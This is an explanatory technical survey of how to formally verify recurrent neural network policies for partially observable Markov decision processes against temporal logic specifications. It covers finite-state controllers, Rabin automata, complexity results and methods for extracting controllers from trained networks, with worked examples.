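# Verifying recurrent neural network policies for partially observable Markov decision processes against temporal logic

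## Partial observation, controllers with memory and temporal logic specifications

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that must act without knowing which situation it is in. The agent takes an action, the situation changes at random with probabilities that depend on the action, and the agent receives an observation that may fit several situations. Researchers use POMDPs to plan for robots, network protocols and healthcare. Because an observation can be ambiguous, a good agent has to remember earlier ones. A common way to give it a memory is to let a recurrent neural network choose the actions. The network carries a vector of real numbers from step to step and updates it with every observation.

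Recurrent networks often control an agent well, but it is hard to prove that they do. Test runs give an estimate, but a safety engineer may want a proof, for instance that with probability at least 0.9 the agent reaches its goal without hitting an obstacle. Formal verification produces such proofs by computing whether a model of the system meets a precisely stated requirement. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, distinguish verification from synthesis, which starts with the model and the requirement and looks for a control strategy that satisfies the requirement. They stress that in both cases the guarantee concerns the model and not the physical machine.

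There are three main ways to get a policy that is proven to satisfy a temporal logic specification. One can build a small finite controller that imitates the network and verify the controller, verify the network itself, or compute a finite controller directly without a network. All three use the same definitions.

### The model and the agent's memory

A POMDP has a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions and a finite set Z of observations. The transition function T gives the probability T(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. The observation function O gives the observation O(s) that the agent receives in s. The agent also knows a distribution b₀ over the start states. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2017), in *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis*, note that a model with random observations, such as readings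 from noisy sensors, can be turned into one of this form with only polynomially more states. If the agent could see the state, the model would be a Markov decision process (MDP). Without any choice of actions, it would be a Markov chain.

A five-state example, adapted from Carr, Jansen and Topcu's *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021), shows why memory matters. States s₀, s₁ and s₂ look alike: in each of them the agent observes "blue". It starts in one of the three, with probability 1/3 each. State s₃ is the goal and s₄ is a trap. The agent recognises both on arrival and can leave neither. In the blue states it can go up or down:

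| Current state | After "up" | After "down" |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | s₁ | s₄ (trap) |
| s₁ | s₁ | s₃ (goal) |
| s₂ | s₃ (goal) | s₄ (trap) |

Nothing random happens after the start. The agent's only trouble is that it does not know where it began.

What it does know at time t is its history, the sequence z₀, a₀, z₁, a₁, …, zₜ of observations and actions so far. A policy (some papers say "strategy") is a rule that turns each history into a probability distribution over the next action. Histories grow without limit, so any practical policy has to compress them. The classical compression is the belief, the probability distribution over states that follows from the history. If the agent holds belief b, takes action a and then observes z′, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

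b′(s′) = (1/c) · Σₛ b(s) · T(s′ | s, a) for every state s′ with O(s′) = z′,

and zero for all other states, where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the agent in the example goes up and observes blue again. From s₀ and s₁ the action leads to s₁, and from s₂ it leads to the goal, which is not blue. The agent must therefore be in s₁, and "down" now wins for certain. As a first move, "down" would have led into the trap with probability 2/3.

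An agent that tracks its belief can do as well at reaching a goal as one that remembers its full history. But Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the number of beliefs grows exponentially with the number of steps, and that a single belief update takes time quadratic in the number of states.

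A recurrent policy replaces the belief with a learned summary. Its memory is the hidden state h, a vector of d real numbers, and at every step the network computes

hₜ = δ̂(hₜ₋₁, zₜ, aₜ₋₁).

An output layer then computes a score u(a) for each action a from hₜ, and a softmax assigns that action the probability exp(u(a)) divided by the sum of exp(u(b)) over all actions b. Carr and colleagues use a long short-term memory layer, a standard recurrent design, for δ̂. Training may make the hidden state resemble the belief, but the architecture does not force it to be a belief.

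A finite-state controller is a policy with finitely many memory nodes. It is a tuple (N, n₀, α, δ), where N is the set of nodes and n₀ is the initial node. In node n, on observation z, the controller draws action a with probability α(a | n, z), then moves to node n′ with probability δ(n′ | n, z, a). A controller with a single node is memoryless because its choice of action depends only on the current observation.

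The papers use different notation. Junges and colleagues write γ for the action rule, while Hudák and colleagues write δ for the action rule and η for the memory update. Hudák and colleagues' update also ignores the action. This matters only if the controller randomises, because its memory then doesn't directly record which action was drawn.

In the example, the memoryless controller "always up" reaches the goal only from s₂, and "always down" only from s₁, so each succeeds with probability 1/3. Memoryless controllers that randomise between up and down can do better, but a controller with two nodes reaches the goal with certainty. In node 0 it goes up and switches to node 1; in node 1 it goes down and switches back. From s₂ the first move reaches the goal. From s₀ and s₁ the first move leads to s₁ and the second reaches the goal.

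### A fixed controller turns the model into a Markov chain

Once the controller is fixed, there are no choices left to make. The POMDP and the controller together form a purely probabilistic system, the induced Markov chain, whose states are pairs (s, n) of a model state and a memory node. With z = O(s), the chain moves from (s, n) to (s′, n′) with probability

P((s′, n′) | (s, n)) = Σₐ α(a | n, z) · T(s′ | s, a) · δ(n′ | n, z, a).

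The three factors follow the order of events: the controller draws an action, the model moves, and the controller updates its memory. The sum is needed because different actions can lead to the same pair. In an example from Junges and colleagues, a controller picks an action with probability 0.5, the model then reaches a certain state with probability 0.6, and the controller stays in its node with probability 0.5, so the corresponding transition has probability 0.5 · 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.15.

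Partial observation still affects this chain through α and δ, which depend on O(s) and not on s. But whoever analyses the chain knows the whole model and can treat every pair (s, n) as a fully visible state, so the probability v of reaching the goal is easy to compute. It satisfies a system of linear equations in which v is 1 at the goal and, at every other state, equals the average of v over the successors, weighted by their probabilities. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, recall the standard theorem that the reachability probabilities are the least non-negative solution of these equations.

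Under "always up", the equation for s₁ is v(s₁) = v(s₁), which any number satisfies, so the word "least" matters. The least solution, 0, is correct because the agent stays in s₁ forever. Therefore v(s₀) = 0, while v(s₂) = 1, and the average over the three start states is 1/3. For the two-node controller, the equations give v = 1 at (s₀, 0), (s₁, 0) and (s₂, 0), and v = 0 at (s₂, 1), where the controller would step down into the trap. The chain never visits (s₂, 1), but its value shows that success depends on the state and the memory node together.

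### Requirements in temporal logic

"Reach the goal" is the simplest sort of requirement. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about programs, can express richer ones. Each state carries labels such as "goal" or "obstacle", and an LTL formula is true or false of a whole run, that is, of the infinite sequence of states that the system passes through. Formulas combine labels with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and the temporal operators:

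- ○ψ ("next"): ψ holds from the following step on.
- □ψ ("always"): ψ holds from every point of the run on.
- ◇ψ ("eventually"): ψ holds from some point of the run on.
- ψ₁ U ψ₂ ("until"): ψ₂ holds from some point on, and ψ₁ holds at every point before that.

Carr and colleagues run their temporal logic experiments on square grids, where an agent moves in the four compass directions and perceives obstacles only in the eight positions around it. Each position is either occupied or free, which gives 2⁸ = 256 observations. Their navigation task uses the formula

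¬X U G,

where X labels the cells with obstacles (some textbooks use the same letter for "next") and G labels the goal. A run satisfies it if the agent reaches G and has touched no obstacle before. An agent that stays safe by never moving violates the formula, since "until" requires the goal to come. A second task makes the agent shuttle between two places on slippery ground, where it slides off to either side with probability 0.1 each:

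□◇G1 ∧ □◇G2 ∧ ¬◇X.

The part □◇G1 means that at every moment a visit to G1 still lies ahead, so the agent visits G1 infinitely often. The same goes for G2, and the last part requires the agent to always avoid obstacles. Even an agent that observed the full state would need memory for this task, because it has to know which of the two places to visit next. Under partial observation, the agent needs memory both to track the task and to estimate the hidden state.

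Because runs are random, a specification usually bounds a probability. P≥0.9(φ) requires that a run satisfy φ with probability at least 0.9, and P≤0.1(◇ crash) allows a crash in at most one run in ten on average. In the example, the two-node controller meets P≥0.9(◇ goal) and "always up" does not. These probabilities are averages over the start states as well as over later chance events. "Always up" has a value of 1/3 because it always succeeds from s₂ and always fails from the other two start states. Similarly, a controller that meets a bound of 0.9 could still fail every time from one unlikely start state.

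Other specifications bound an expected cost. E≤λ(◇ goal) requires the expected total cost up to the goal, without discounting, to be at most λ. With a cost of 1 per step, the two-node controller has an expected cost of 5/3, the average of two steps from s₀, two from s₁ and one from s₂. "Always up" has infinite expected cost by the usual convention, because it misses the goal with positive probability. Carr and colleagues use this kind of specification for a delivery task where the agent should visit G1 and then G2 in as few steps as possible.

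### From a formula to an automaton

The linear equations above handle "reach the goal" but not "visit G1 and G2 infinitely often", because no finite part of a run determines whether the second property holds. The standard approach is to translate the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the labels of the run one step at a time. It has a set Q of states, a start state q₀, a transition function, and a list of pairs (Lᵢ, Kᵢ) of subsets of Q. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, it visits some state of Lᵢ infinitely often and every state of Kᵢ only finitely often.

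Three states are enough for ¬X U G, namely "waiting", "done" and "failed". The automaton stays in "waiting" until it reads G, which moves it to "done", or X, which moves it to "failed", and it never leaves either of those states. The single pair is L = {done}, K = {failed}. The shuttle formula needs four states. The automaton stays in the first state until it reads G1 and in the second until it reads G2. It then enters the third, "round complete", from which it starts again. If it reads an obstacle in any state, it moves to the fourth, "failed", and stays there. With L = {round complete} and K = {failed}, it accepts exactly the runs that complete infinitely many rounds and never touch an obstacle.

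The next step is to form the product of the model and the automaton, whose states are pairs (s, q). Whenever the model moves to s′, the automaton reads the labels of s′ and updates q. With a fixed controller, the product is a Markov chain over triples (s, q, n). With probability 1, a finite Markov chain eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and in which it visits every state infinitely often. Such a set is accepting if, for some pair, it contains a state from Lᵢ and none from Kᵢ. The probability that the formula holds equals the probability of reaching an accepting set, which can again be computed by solving linear equations. If the controller is not yet fixed, accepting end components replace these sets. They are sets of states in which the agent can choose to remain forever while meeting the acceptance condition.

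In the worst case, translating a formula produces an automaton whose number of states is doubly exponential in the formula's length. Carr and colleagues state the bound in terms of the number of labels, but length is the usual measure. Good translators produce far smaller automata for most formulas, and the formulas in the grid experiments are very small.

### Checking is easy, finding is hard

Checking a given controller therefore requires only graph analysis and solving a system of linear equations with at most |S| · |Q| · |N| unknowns. Carr, Jansen and colleagues note in *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) that this takes polynomial time in the size of this product. They cite probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm as able to handle Markov chains with billions of states.

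Finding a good controller is a different problem. On the grid, even a two-node controller without randomness has to fix an action and a next node for each of its 512 combinations of node and observation. With four actions and two nodes, there are eight options per combination, or about 10⁴⁶² controllers in all. There are theorems on the hardness of this search for POMDPs. The number of controllers alone would not show that it is hard, because clever algorithms routinely search large spaces.

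What can be computed depends on the objective and on which policies are allowed. For a given λ strictly between 0 and 1, it is undecidable whether some policy reaches the goal with probability at least λ, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly for every POMDP. Approximation is also undecidable, even for agents that receive no information at all. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) cites the result that, even when one of the following two cases is guaranteed to hold, no algorithm can always tell which: some sequence of actions succeeds with probability at least 0.99, or every sequence succeeds with probability at most 0.01. Because a finite sequence of actions needs only finite memory, the problem remains undecidable for controllers with finitely many nodes when the number of nodes is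 not bounded in advance.

Deciding whether some policy succeeds with probability exactly 1 is easier. This problem is EXPTIME-complete, so it can be solved in exponential time but not substantially faster in general. Deciding whether policies can get arbitrarily close to 1 is again undecidable, as Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) report in the survey of known results in *Revealing POMDPs*. The group's 2024 paper on small memory gives an example in which the two questions have different answers. A blind agent can "wait", which moves it at some random moment from an unsafe state to a safe one, or "commit", which wins in the safe state and loses for ever in the unsafe one. The longer it waits before committing, the closer its chance of success gets to 1, but no policy reaches 1.

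| Question about reaching the goal | Any policy | Any finite number of nodes | Fixed number of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With probability 1? | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | NP-complete |
| With probability arbitrarily close to 1? | undecidable | undecidable | NP-complete |
| With probability at least λ? | undecidable | undecidable | ETR-complete |

Fixing the number of nodes makes every question in the table decidable, but not easy. ETR-complete problems are as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. That problem is at least as hard as any problem in NP and can be solved with a polynomial amount of computer memory. The polynomials arise because the transition formula multiplies the unknown probabilities in α and δ together.

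Complexity theorists usually study LTL through parity objectives, a standard form into which every LTL formula can be translated. For these objectives, only one entry in the first two columns changes: it is undecidable whether some policy with unlimited memory satisfies the objective with probability 1. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that the question is EXPTIME-complete for policies with finite memory, and the same holds if the objective need only hold with positive probability. Both papers by Carr, Jansen and Topcu cite EXPTIME-completeness as the difficulty of finding limited-memory controllers for temporal logic in general. This understates the difficulty for a specification such as P≥0.9(φ), because the threshold question remains undecidable even for finite memory.

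The proof of the EXPTIME result also gives a bound on memory. If any finite controller succeeds with probability 1, then one with at most 2^(3·d·|S|) nodes does, where d is the number of priority levels in the parity objective. In one case with five states and d = 2, the bound is about a billion nodes, but two are enough. Some POMDPs do need exponentially many nodes, so any general bound must be at least exponential, but this bound is a poor guide to what a typical problem requires.

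The results are similar when the aim is to minimise a discounted cost, in which later costs count for less. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, consider each class of controller in turn. Deciding whether some deterministic memoryless controller meets a target cost is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because one can check a guessed controller by solving linear equations and comparing the result with the target. This argument fails for randomised controllers of a given size, because the best probabilities may be irrational and so impossible to write down as a finite guess. Vlassis and colleagues showed that this problem is NP-hard and at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given integer, a question whose exact difficulty had by then been open for more than 35 years.

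Some restricted classes of POMDP avoid this undecidability. In a revealing POMDP, each state the agent enters has a positive probability of being revealed to it, so the agent occasionally learns exactly which state it is in. Asadi and colleagues proved that, for this class, the maximum probability of satisfying any parity objective can be approximated in exponential time. The condition is demanding, though, and fails when an agent's sensors never determine its exact position.

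For POMDPs in general, checking a controller is easier than finding one, which suggests separating the two tasks. Any method, however unreliable, may propose a controller, because the check afterwards is exact. This procedure is sound but incomplete, since every controller it accepts meets the specification, but it may fail to find one that exists. Recurrent networks are an attractive source of proposals because they learn from simulated runs and never have to enumerate beliefs or controllers. However, their hidden state is continuous, so the pairs of state and memory no longer form a finite chain, and Hudák and colleagues note that the value of such a policy usually has to come from simulation. A trained network's memory must therefore be converted into finitely many nodes before a model checker of this kind can be applied.

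## Extracting a finite-state controller from a recurrent network and checking it

Extraction uses the recurrent network only to find a good policy. A finite-state controller then imitates the network, and a model checker computes the controller's value. The controller replaces the network in the agent, so nothing needs to be proved about the network. Imitation errors can make the controller perform worse than the network, but they cannot make its certificate false, because the model checker checks the controller itself.

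Extraction works well only if a small controller is good enough. Hudák and colleagues, whose system Lexpop appeared in February 2026, rely on two empirical observations. A recurrent policy often has a smaller finite-state representation, and a hard POMDP often has a small controller whose value is close to optimal. When a POMDP needs a controller with exponentially many nodes, a small controller will be a poor copy of the network's policy.

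Even when the aim is a finite controller, there is reason to train a recurrent network first, because finite memory is hard to train directly. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, could not train good finite-memory networks from scratch on Atari video games, although ordinary recurrent networks learned the same games. Hudák and colleagues had the same difficulty when they trained their finite-memory network directly with reinforcement learning. The discrete memory hampered exploration, and training converged much more slowly.

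### Training the network

In 2019, Carr and colleagues trained their networks by imitation. They computed a policy for the underlying MDP, which is easy even for large models, and used it as an expert that sees the state. They ran this expert from many different states and replaced each state in the record with its observation. A long short-term memory network then learned to predict the expert's action from the observations and actions before it. For very large grids, they could use runs from a smaller grid because the agent perceives only its immediate surroundings, so both grids have the same observations and actions.

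In the five-state example, the expert goes up from s₀ and s₂ and down from s₁. The agent observes blue in all three states, so "up" is the first move in two out of three training runs. Carr and colleagues calculate in their 2021 paper that such a network therefore goes up at the start with probability 0.67. If it goes up and sees blue again, it always goes down, as the expert does at that point. The second move is right, but always going up first would be better than choosing at random.

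Carr and colleagues call their scheme QMDP, after a rule for choosing actions from a belief. The rule computes the value Q(s, a) of each action for an agent that sees the state, then averages over the belief:

Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) · Q(s, a).

In the example, "up" gets the value 1 because an agent that could see the state would still win after going up from any blue state. "Down" gets 1/3. The QMDP rule would therefore always go up first, which is optimal. But the training runs come from the expert rather than the QMDP rule, and the network copies the expert's state-dependent choices as if they were random.

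Both the rule and the expert ignore the value of information. The rule in effect assumes that the agent will see the state after its next action, so it never chooses an action that only gathers information. The expert already knows the full state. This matters in RockSample, a standard test problem in which a rover crosses a grid and should drill only the good rocks. A "check" action gives a noisy reading of whether a rock is good, but the expert never checks, so the network has no examples of checking to learn from. Carr and colleagues worked around this by forcing the agent to check the nearest rock from time to time, which they describe as far from optimal. The problem is milder in their navigation tasks, where the agent perceives nearby obstacles without taking a separate action.

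In temporal logic tasks such as the shuttle task, the network must also remember how far the task has progressed. The 2021 paper therefore adds a "task-aware" variant, in which the expert acts in the product of the model and the Rabin automaton and maximises the probability of reaching an accepting end component. The expert's choices then depend on the automaton's state as well as the position on the grid.

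In Lexpop, Hudák and colleagues train the network without an expert. They use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes successful actions more likely and limits how much each update can change the policy. The network receives only observations while it acts, so using a step to check something can lead to a better decision later. The network can therefore learn to gather information, but PPO has to find the benefit by trial and error. A bonus for keeping the choices random encourages exploration.

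PPO needs many simulated runs. The model checker Storm can simulate a POMDP, but Hudák and colleagues found it too slow for training. They use Storm to read the model and write its transition probabilities to sparse tables, which a separate simulator uses to advance 256 runs in parallel. With this setup, 4,000 training iterations took about 23 minutes on a laptop processor.

The training reward differs from the specification. When the aim is to reach a target with high probability, the agent gets 40 points for arriving and no penalty for failing, because penalties tended to make agents too cautious. Training also discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.995 per step, so a target 100 steps away counts for about 0.61 of its full value, whereas the specifications have no discounting. With a factor of 0.999, learning did not work properly, and with 0.99, the best policy changed significantly.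 These compromises don't affect the guarantee, because the final check uses the original specification.

Lexpop supports only two kinds of objective, the probability of reaching a target and the expected reward collected on the way there. The formula ¬X U G can be expressed as reaching a target if the model stops at obstacles and at the goal. The shuttle formula cannot be expressed this way directly, because reaching a target once does not satisfy it. A model checker could still check an extracted controller against that formula, but training would need a reward that represents shuttling forever.

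### Memory written by hand

The 2019 system took only its action rule from the network. An engineer wrote the memory update δ by hand, using knowledge of the task. Carr and colleagues give the example of a controller that moves to the next node whenever an observation repeats. To detect a repeat, the controller's nodes must record which observations it has already had, not just a count. The engineer also chose the number of nodes, for example c + 1 for a family of mazes with c + 2 rows.

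With δ fixed, Carr and colleagues formed the product of the POMDP and this memory, so that the current node became part of the network's input. They trained the network on runs generated in the product, then queried it for a distribution over actions at every pair of node and observation. These distributions form the action rule α(a | n, z), which is therefore defined for every pair. But each query contains only the current node and observation, so whatever the network had learned to store in its hidden state is lost.

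### Quantizing the network's own memory

Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, replaced the hand-written update with one that comes from the network. They adapted a technique called quantized bottleneck insertion, which Koul and colleagues had developed to explain how game-playing networks use their memory. For a POMDP with finitely many observations it works as follows:

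1. Run the trained network many times and record its hidden states.
2. Train an autoencoder on them. Its encoder E squeezes a hidden state h into B numbers, rounding turns each number into −1, 0 or 1, and its decoder D tries to reconstruct h from the result.
3. Insert the autoencoder into the network, so that the hidden state has to pass through the bottleneck at every step.
4. Run the modified network and record each transition: the current code (the vector of −1s, 0s and 1s), the action, the next observation and the next code.
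5. Turn every code that has occurred into a memory node, enter the recorded transitions in a table for δ, and read α from the network's output layer.

Rounding makes step 2 awkward. Networks learn by following gradients, and a rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero. Koul and colleagues use a straight-through estimator, which rounds when computing the output but treats the rounding as if it were not there when computing the gradient. They also replace the usual activation function tanh(x), which is steepest at zero and so rarely settles there, with

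φ(x) = 1.5 · tanh(x) + 0.5 · tanh(−3x).

The slopes of the two terms cancel at x = 0, so the function is flat around zero and units can settle on 0 as well as on −1 and 1.

If the reconstruction were perfect, the network would behave as before. In practice it has small errors, which Koul and colleagues correct for by training the modified network to reproduce the original network's probabilities for each action. They found this more stable than training it to reproduce only the chosen action.

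A bottleneck with B units has 3^B possible codes, but a network may use very few of them. In one of Koul and colleagues' experiments with the game Pong, the bottleneck had 64 units, which allow about 3 · 10³⁰ codes, but only 373 occurred. A standard minimisation algorithm, which merges nodes that lead to the same behaviour, reduced these to three nodes, and the resulting machine still scored the maximum of 21. On artificial tasks where the smallest machine is known, the procedure usually recovered it.

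Carr and colleagues use the symbol B_h for two different quantities in both their 2020 and 2021 papers. They define it as the number of bottleneck units, which allows up to 3^B_h memory nodes, but in the experiments it is the maximum number of nodes. Eight units allow up to 6,561 nodes, while two units are enough for eight nodes. The reported controllers are small, so "B_h = 8" in the results should be read as a maximum of eight nodes. Neither paper explains how the procedure enforces this limit.

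The timing of observations also affects what the model checker receives. In the general definition, δ uses the observation the agent had when it chose its action, but the table in step 4 uses the observation that arrives afterwards. The transition formula for the induced chain then needs O(s′) instead of O(s) as the input to δ, and the chain is still finite.

The code may not contain all the information that the network carries from one step to the next. Koul and colleagues place the bottleneck in the feedback loop, so the next step starts from the rounded state. Carr and colleagues describe it as sitting directly before the output layer. If the recurrent layer still passes on its unrounded state, two hidden states with the same code can have different successors, even after the same action and observation. Carr and colleagues acknowledge that such conflicts can occur. They mention that δ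 could be randomized using the observed frequency of each successor, but decided that the extra sampling was not worthwhile. Their update is deterministic, and they rely on additional nodes to keep differing cases apart.

### Blank entries and rare situations

The transition table has one entry for each combination of node, action and observation. With eight nodes, four actions and 256 observations, the table has 8,192 entries, and a finite number of simulated runs may leave many of them blank. Neither Koul and colleagues nor Carr and colleagues say what the controller does at a blank entry. The minimisation algorithm that Koul and colleagues use offers a hint, since Paull and Unger published it in 1959 for "incompletely specified" machines. Such an algorithm can leave blanks open and merge nodes as long as their filled entries agree, but then the merging determines how the machine behaves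 in situations that never arose in the simulated runs.

Missing entries in the extracted controller's table matter for verification because a model checker follows every transition that has positive probability, however small, and needs an entry for each one. They hardly matter to someone who wants to understand the network. Any way of filling them in gives a valid certificate, provided that the agent uses the same entries when it runs. A cautious choice would be to count every run that reaches a missing entry as a failure. The computed probability of success would then be a lower bound, whatever the controller actually did there.

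Errors in rare situations can greatly affect performance. In the game Breakout, the player must press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board. Koul and colleagues' quantized network did not press it and waited until time ran out, because the autoencoder had reconstructed the hidden state poorly in this uncommon situation. The original network scored 773 points, and the best quantized version scored 423.

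Extracting a machine also does not guarantee that a person can understand the policy. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) found that minimisation merges nodes that mean quite different things to a human. In Pac-Man, a single node of the minimal machine covered both scenes with a ghost right next to the player and scenes with no threat. They therefore worked with the full machines and concentrated on decision points, the nodes where the next step depends on the observation. One machine for a bowling game had 630 nodes, but only five were decision points.

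They then removed the branches at these points one by one and kept each removal that did not lower the measured score. In all seven Atari games, they could remove every decision point without lowering the score, which left a fixed sequence of actions that ignored the screen. In Pong, the network had been choosing between routines based on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, which had no bearing on success. Minimising the machine before checking it is still a good idea, because model checking does not depend on what the nodes mean, but a small machine does not prove that the policy responds sensibly to what it observes.

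The seven games were deterministic, so a fixed sequence of actions could win each one. When Danesh and colleagues added randomness to the Atari games, the codes from different runs were mostly disjoint. This is a concern for POMDPs, which are random by nature. If every new run brings new codes, the transition table is never complete, because more simulation adds both nodes and missing entries. Danesh and colleagues could not tell whether their quantization caused this or the networks had memorised many separate routines.

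*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that Carr and colleagues' discretisation grows exponentially with the dimension of the hidden state, which would restrict it to small networks. This is too strong as stated, because the exponent is the number of bottleneck units, which the designer chooses, and the Pong experiment shows how few codes may occur. But if a larger hidden state needs more units for a faithful copy, the method does not prevent the number of codes from growing, and the random Atari games suggest that it can.

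### Learning an automaton from recorded runs

Lexpop can also reconstruct a controller from the network's behaviour alone, using Alergia, an algorithm from the 1990s that learns probabilistic automata from examples. Hudák and colleagues let the trained network act for about a million steps and record only the observations and actions. Alergia then learns the controller from these records in three stages.

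The extraction begins by arranging the recorded runs in a prefix tree. The root stands for the empty history, each branch adds one observation and one action, and runs with the same beginning share a path. The tree is already a finite controller that reproduces the recorded behaviour, but it is very large and does not define an action for any history that is not in the data.

Next, Alergia looks for nodes of the tree that it can merge. Two nodes are compatible if the network behaved in the same way after both histories, as far as the data can tell. Hudák and colleagues test this with a χ² test of homogeneity. If the network had the same action probabilities at both nodes, one could estimate them from the pooled data and predict how often each action should occur at each node. The statistic

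χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

measures how far the actual counts are from that prediction. The algorithm compares the nodes' successors in the same way, and their successors in turn, because histories that call for the same action now may call for different ones later.

The network from the five-state example shows the test at work. Suppose there are 900 runs, with 600 going up first and 300 going down. In about 400 of the runs that go up, the agent sees blue again, and it then always goes down. The counts are 600 to 300 at the first node and 0 to 400 at the second, which gives χ² ≈ 495. At the usual 5 per cent level, anything above 3.84 counts as a difference, so the nodes stay separate and the controller keeps the memory that it needs. With only four runs, the counts might be 3 to 1 and 0 to 2. The statistic would be 3, the algorithm would merge the nodes,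 and the controller could no longer tell its first move from its second. (Statisticians would not trust the test with so few runs in any case.)

Finally, Alergia estimates the probabilities from the pooled counts of each merged node. It learns a joint distribution over the action and the next node, written here as α(a | n, z) · δ(n′ | n, z, a). Earlier versions of the algorithm used a test based on Hoeffding's inequality. According to Hudák and colleagues, the χ² test is better at telling nodes apart but leads to slightly larger controllers.

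If the network behaves exactly like some finite-state controller, Alergia is guaranteed to find a controller with the same structure once it has enough data. No theorem gives the amount needed for a particular network, and many networks may not be equivalent to any finite controller. In practice, large sets of observations and actions spread the data over many branches, leaving little in each. The size of the learned controller also depends on the data and is hard to control. On seven test models, the average size ranged from 4 to 20 nodes. As with the quantized bottleneck, some observations may never have followed a given node in the data, and Hudák and colleagues do not describe how the learned controller handles them.

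Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, learn automata from queries instead of recorded runs. They use Angluin's L\*, an algorithm that needs answers to two kinds of question: whether a given sequence belongs to the language, and whether a proposed automaton is correct. They answer the first kind by running the network on the sequence, and the second by comparing the automaton with a finite abstraction of the network's state space.

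Querying the network can test histories that a simulation would hardly ever produce, which would help with rare situations. But Weiss and colleagues' networks only accept or reject a sequence, while a policy returns probabilities for several actions, so the method would have to be extended before it could produce controllers. It could also query histories that are impossible in the POMDP. Recorded runs contain only possible histories, but mostly common ones.

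### A copy with a fixed number of nodes

Lexpop's other extraction method trains a second network whose memory is finite from the start. Hudák and colleagues designed it to overcome three weaknesses of quantized bottlenecks. Each additional bottleneck unit triples the number of possible codes, so the designer has little control over the size of the controller. Their memory update is deterministic, whereas a random update can do more with the same number of nodes. Their straight-through estimator gives biased gradients because it computes them as if there were no rounding.

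In the new network, the designer sets the number of nodes |N| in advance. The memory is a vector with one component per node, and a 1 in the third position means the controller is in node 3. At each step the network computes a score pᵢ for every node, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next node.

Drawing a node at random is a jump, so it blocks gradients just as rounding does. The remedy is the Gumbel-softmax trick. If one adds independent random numbers gᵢ from the standard Gumbel distribution to the scores and picks the node with the highest total, each node comes up with exactly its softmax probability. All the randomness is now in the gᵢ, which do not depend on the network's weights. Picking the highest total is still a jump, so training replaces it with the smooth function

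m = softmax((p + g) / τ).

The temperature τ controls how close the memory vector m is to selecting a single node. For two nodes with totals of 0.2 and −0.3, m is about (0.62, 0.38) at τ = 1, a blend of both nodes, and about (0.99, 0.01) at τ = 0.1. Training starts with a high temperature, which gives smooth gradients, and gradually lowers it until m puts almost all its weight on one node.

The second network learns to predict the original network's actions from the same million steps that Alergia uses. It is larger than the original so that it can express as much of the policy as possible without memory. Random dropout in the recurrent part makes it less likely to use memory it doesn't need. Hudák and colleagues allowed it three nodes for single POMDPs and up to ten for the largest problems in which one controller has to work for many models.

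To obtain the controller, they take each pair of node n and observation z, set the memory to exactly n, feed in z, and run the network for one step. The output action probabilities become α(· | n, z), and the node probabilities become the memory update. They then remove nodes that the controller can never reach. Their test model with the most observations has about 158,000, so three nodes require about 474,000 network steps, which is a modest amount of work for a small network.

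This procedure fills in the entries for every pair. For a pair that never occurred in the data, however, the entries are extrapolated and are not guaranteed to match what the original network would have done. The model checker will at least include the consequences in the controller's value, so a bad guess in a reachable situation lowers the result. The method has no counterpart to Alergia's convergence theorem, but Hudák and colleagues report that it often does better in practice and that its main advantage is control over size.

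In some models, certain actions are available only in some states. During training, the simulator replaces a forbidden action with a random permitted one, and the agent gets no signal of the change. For extraction, Hudák and colleagues remove the forbidden actions from the network's output before recording its behaviour. This slightly affected performance but made extraction more stable. The controller therefore imitates a policy slightly different from the one PPO trained.

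### Checking the copy

The controller now has the form (N, n₀, α, δ), so a model checker can build the induced Markov chain and solve its linear equations. Carr and colleagues use PRISM for temporal logic and Storm for expected costs. Lexpop also uses Storm.

In the five-state example, a faithful copy of the imitating network has two nodes. In node 0 it goes up with probability 2/3, switching to node 1, and down with probability 1/3. In node 1 it always goes down. The equations for the probability v of reaching the goal are

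v(s₀, 0) = 2/3 · v(s₁, 1) + 1/3 · 0
v(s₁, 0) = 2/3 · v(s₁, 1) + 1/3 · 1
v(s₂, 0) = 2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 0
v(s₁, 1) = 1.

The solution is 2/3 for (s₀, 0), 1 for (s₁, 0) and 2/3 for (s₂, 0). The three starts are equally likely, so the controller reaches the goal with probability 7/9, or about 0.78, and violates the requirement of at least 0.9. The extracted controller copies the network exactly, so the shortfall comes entirely from training on an expert that could see the state.

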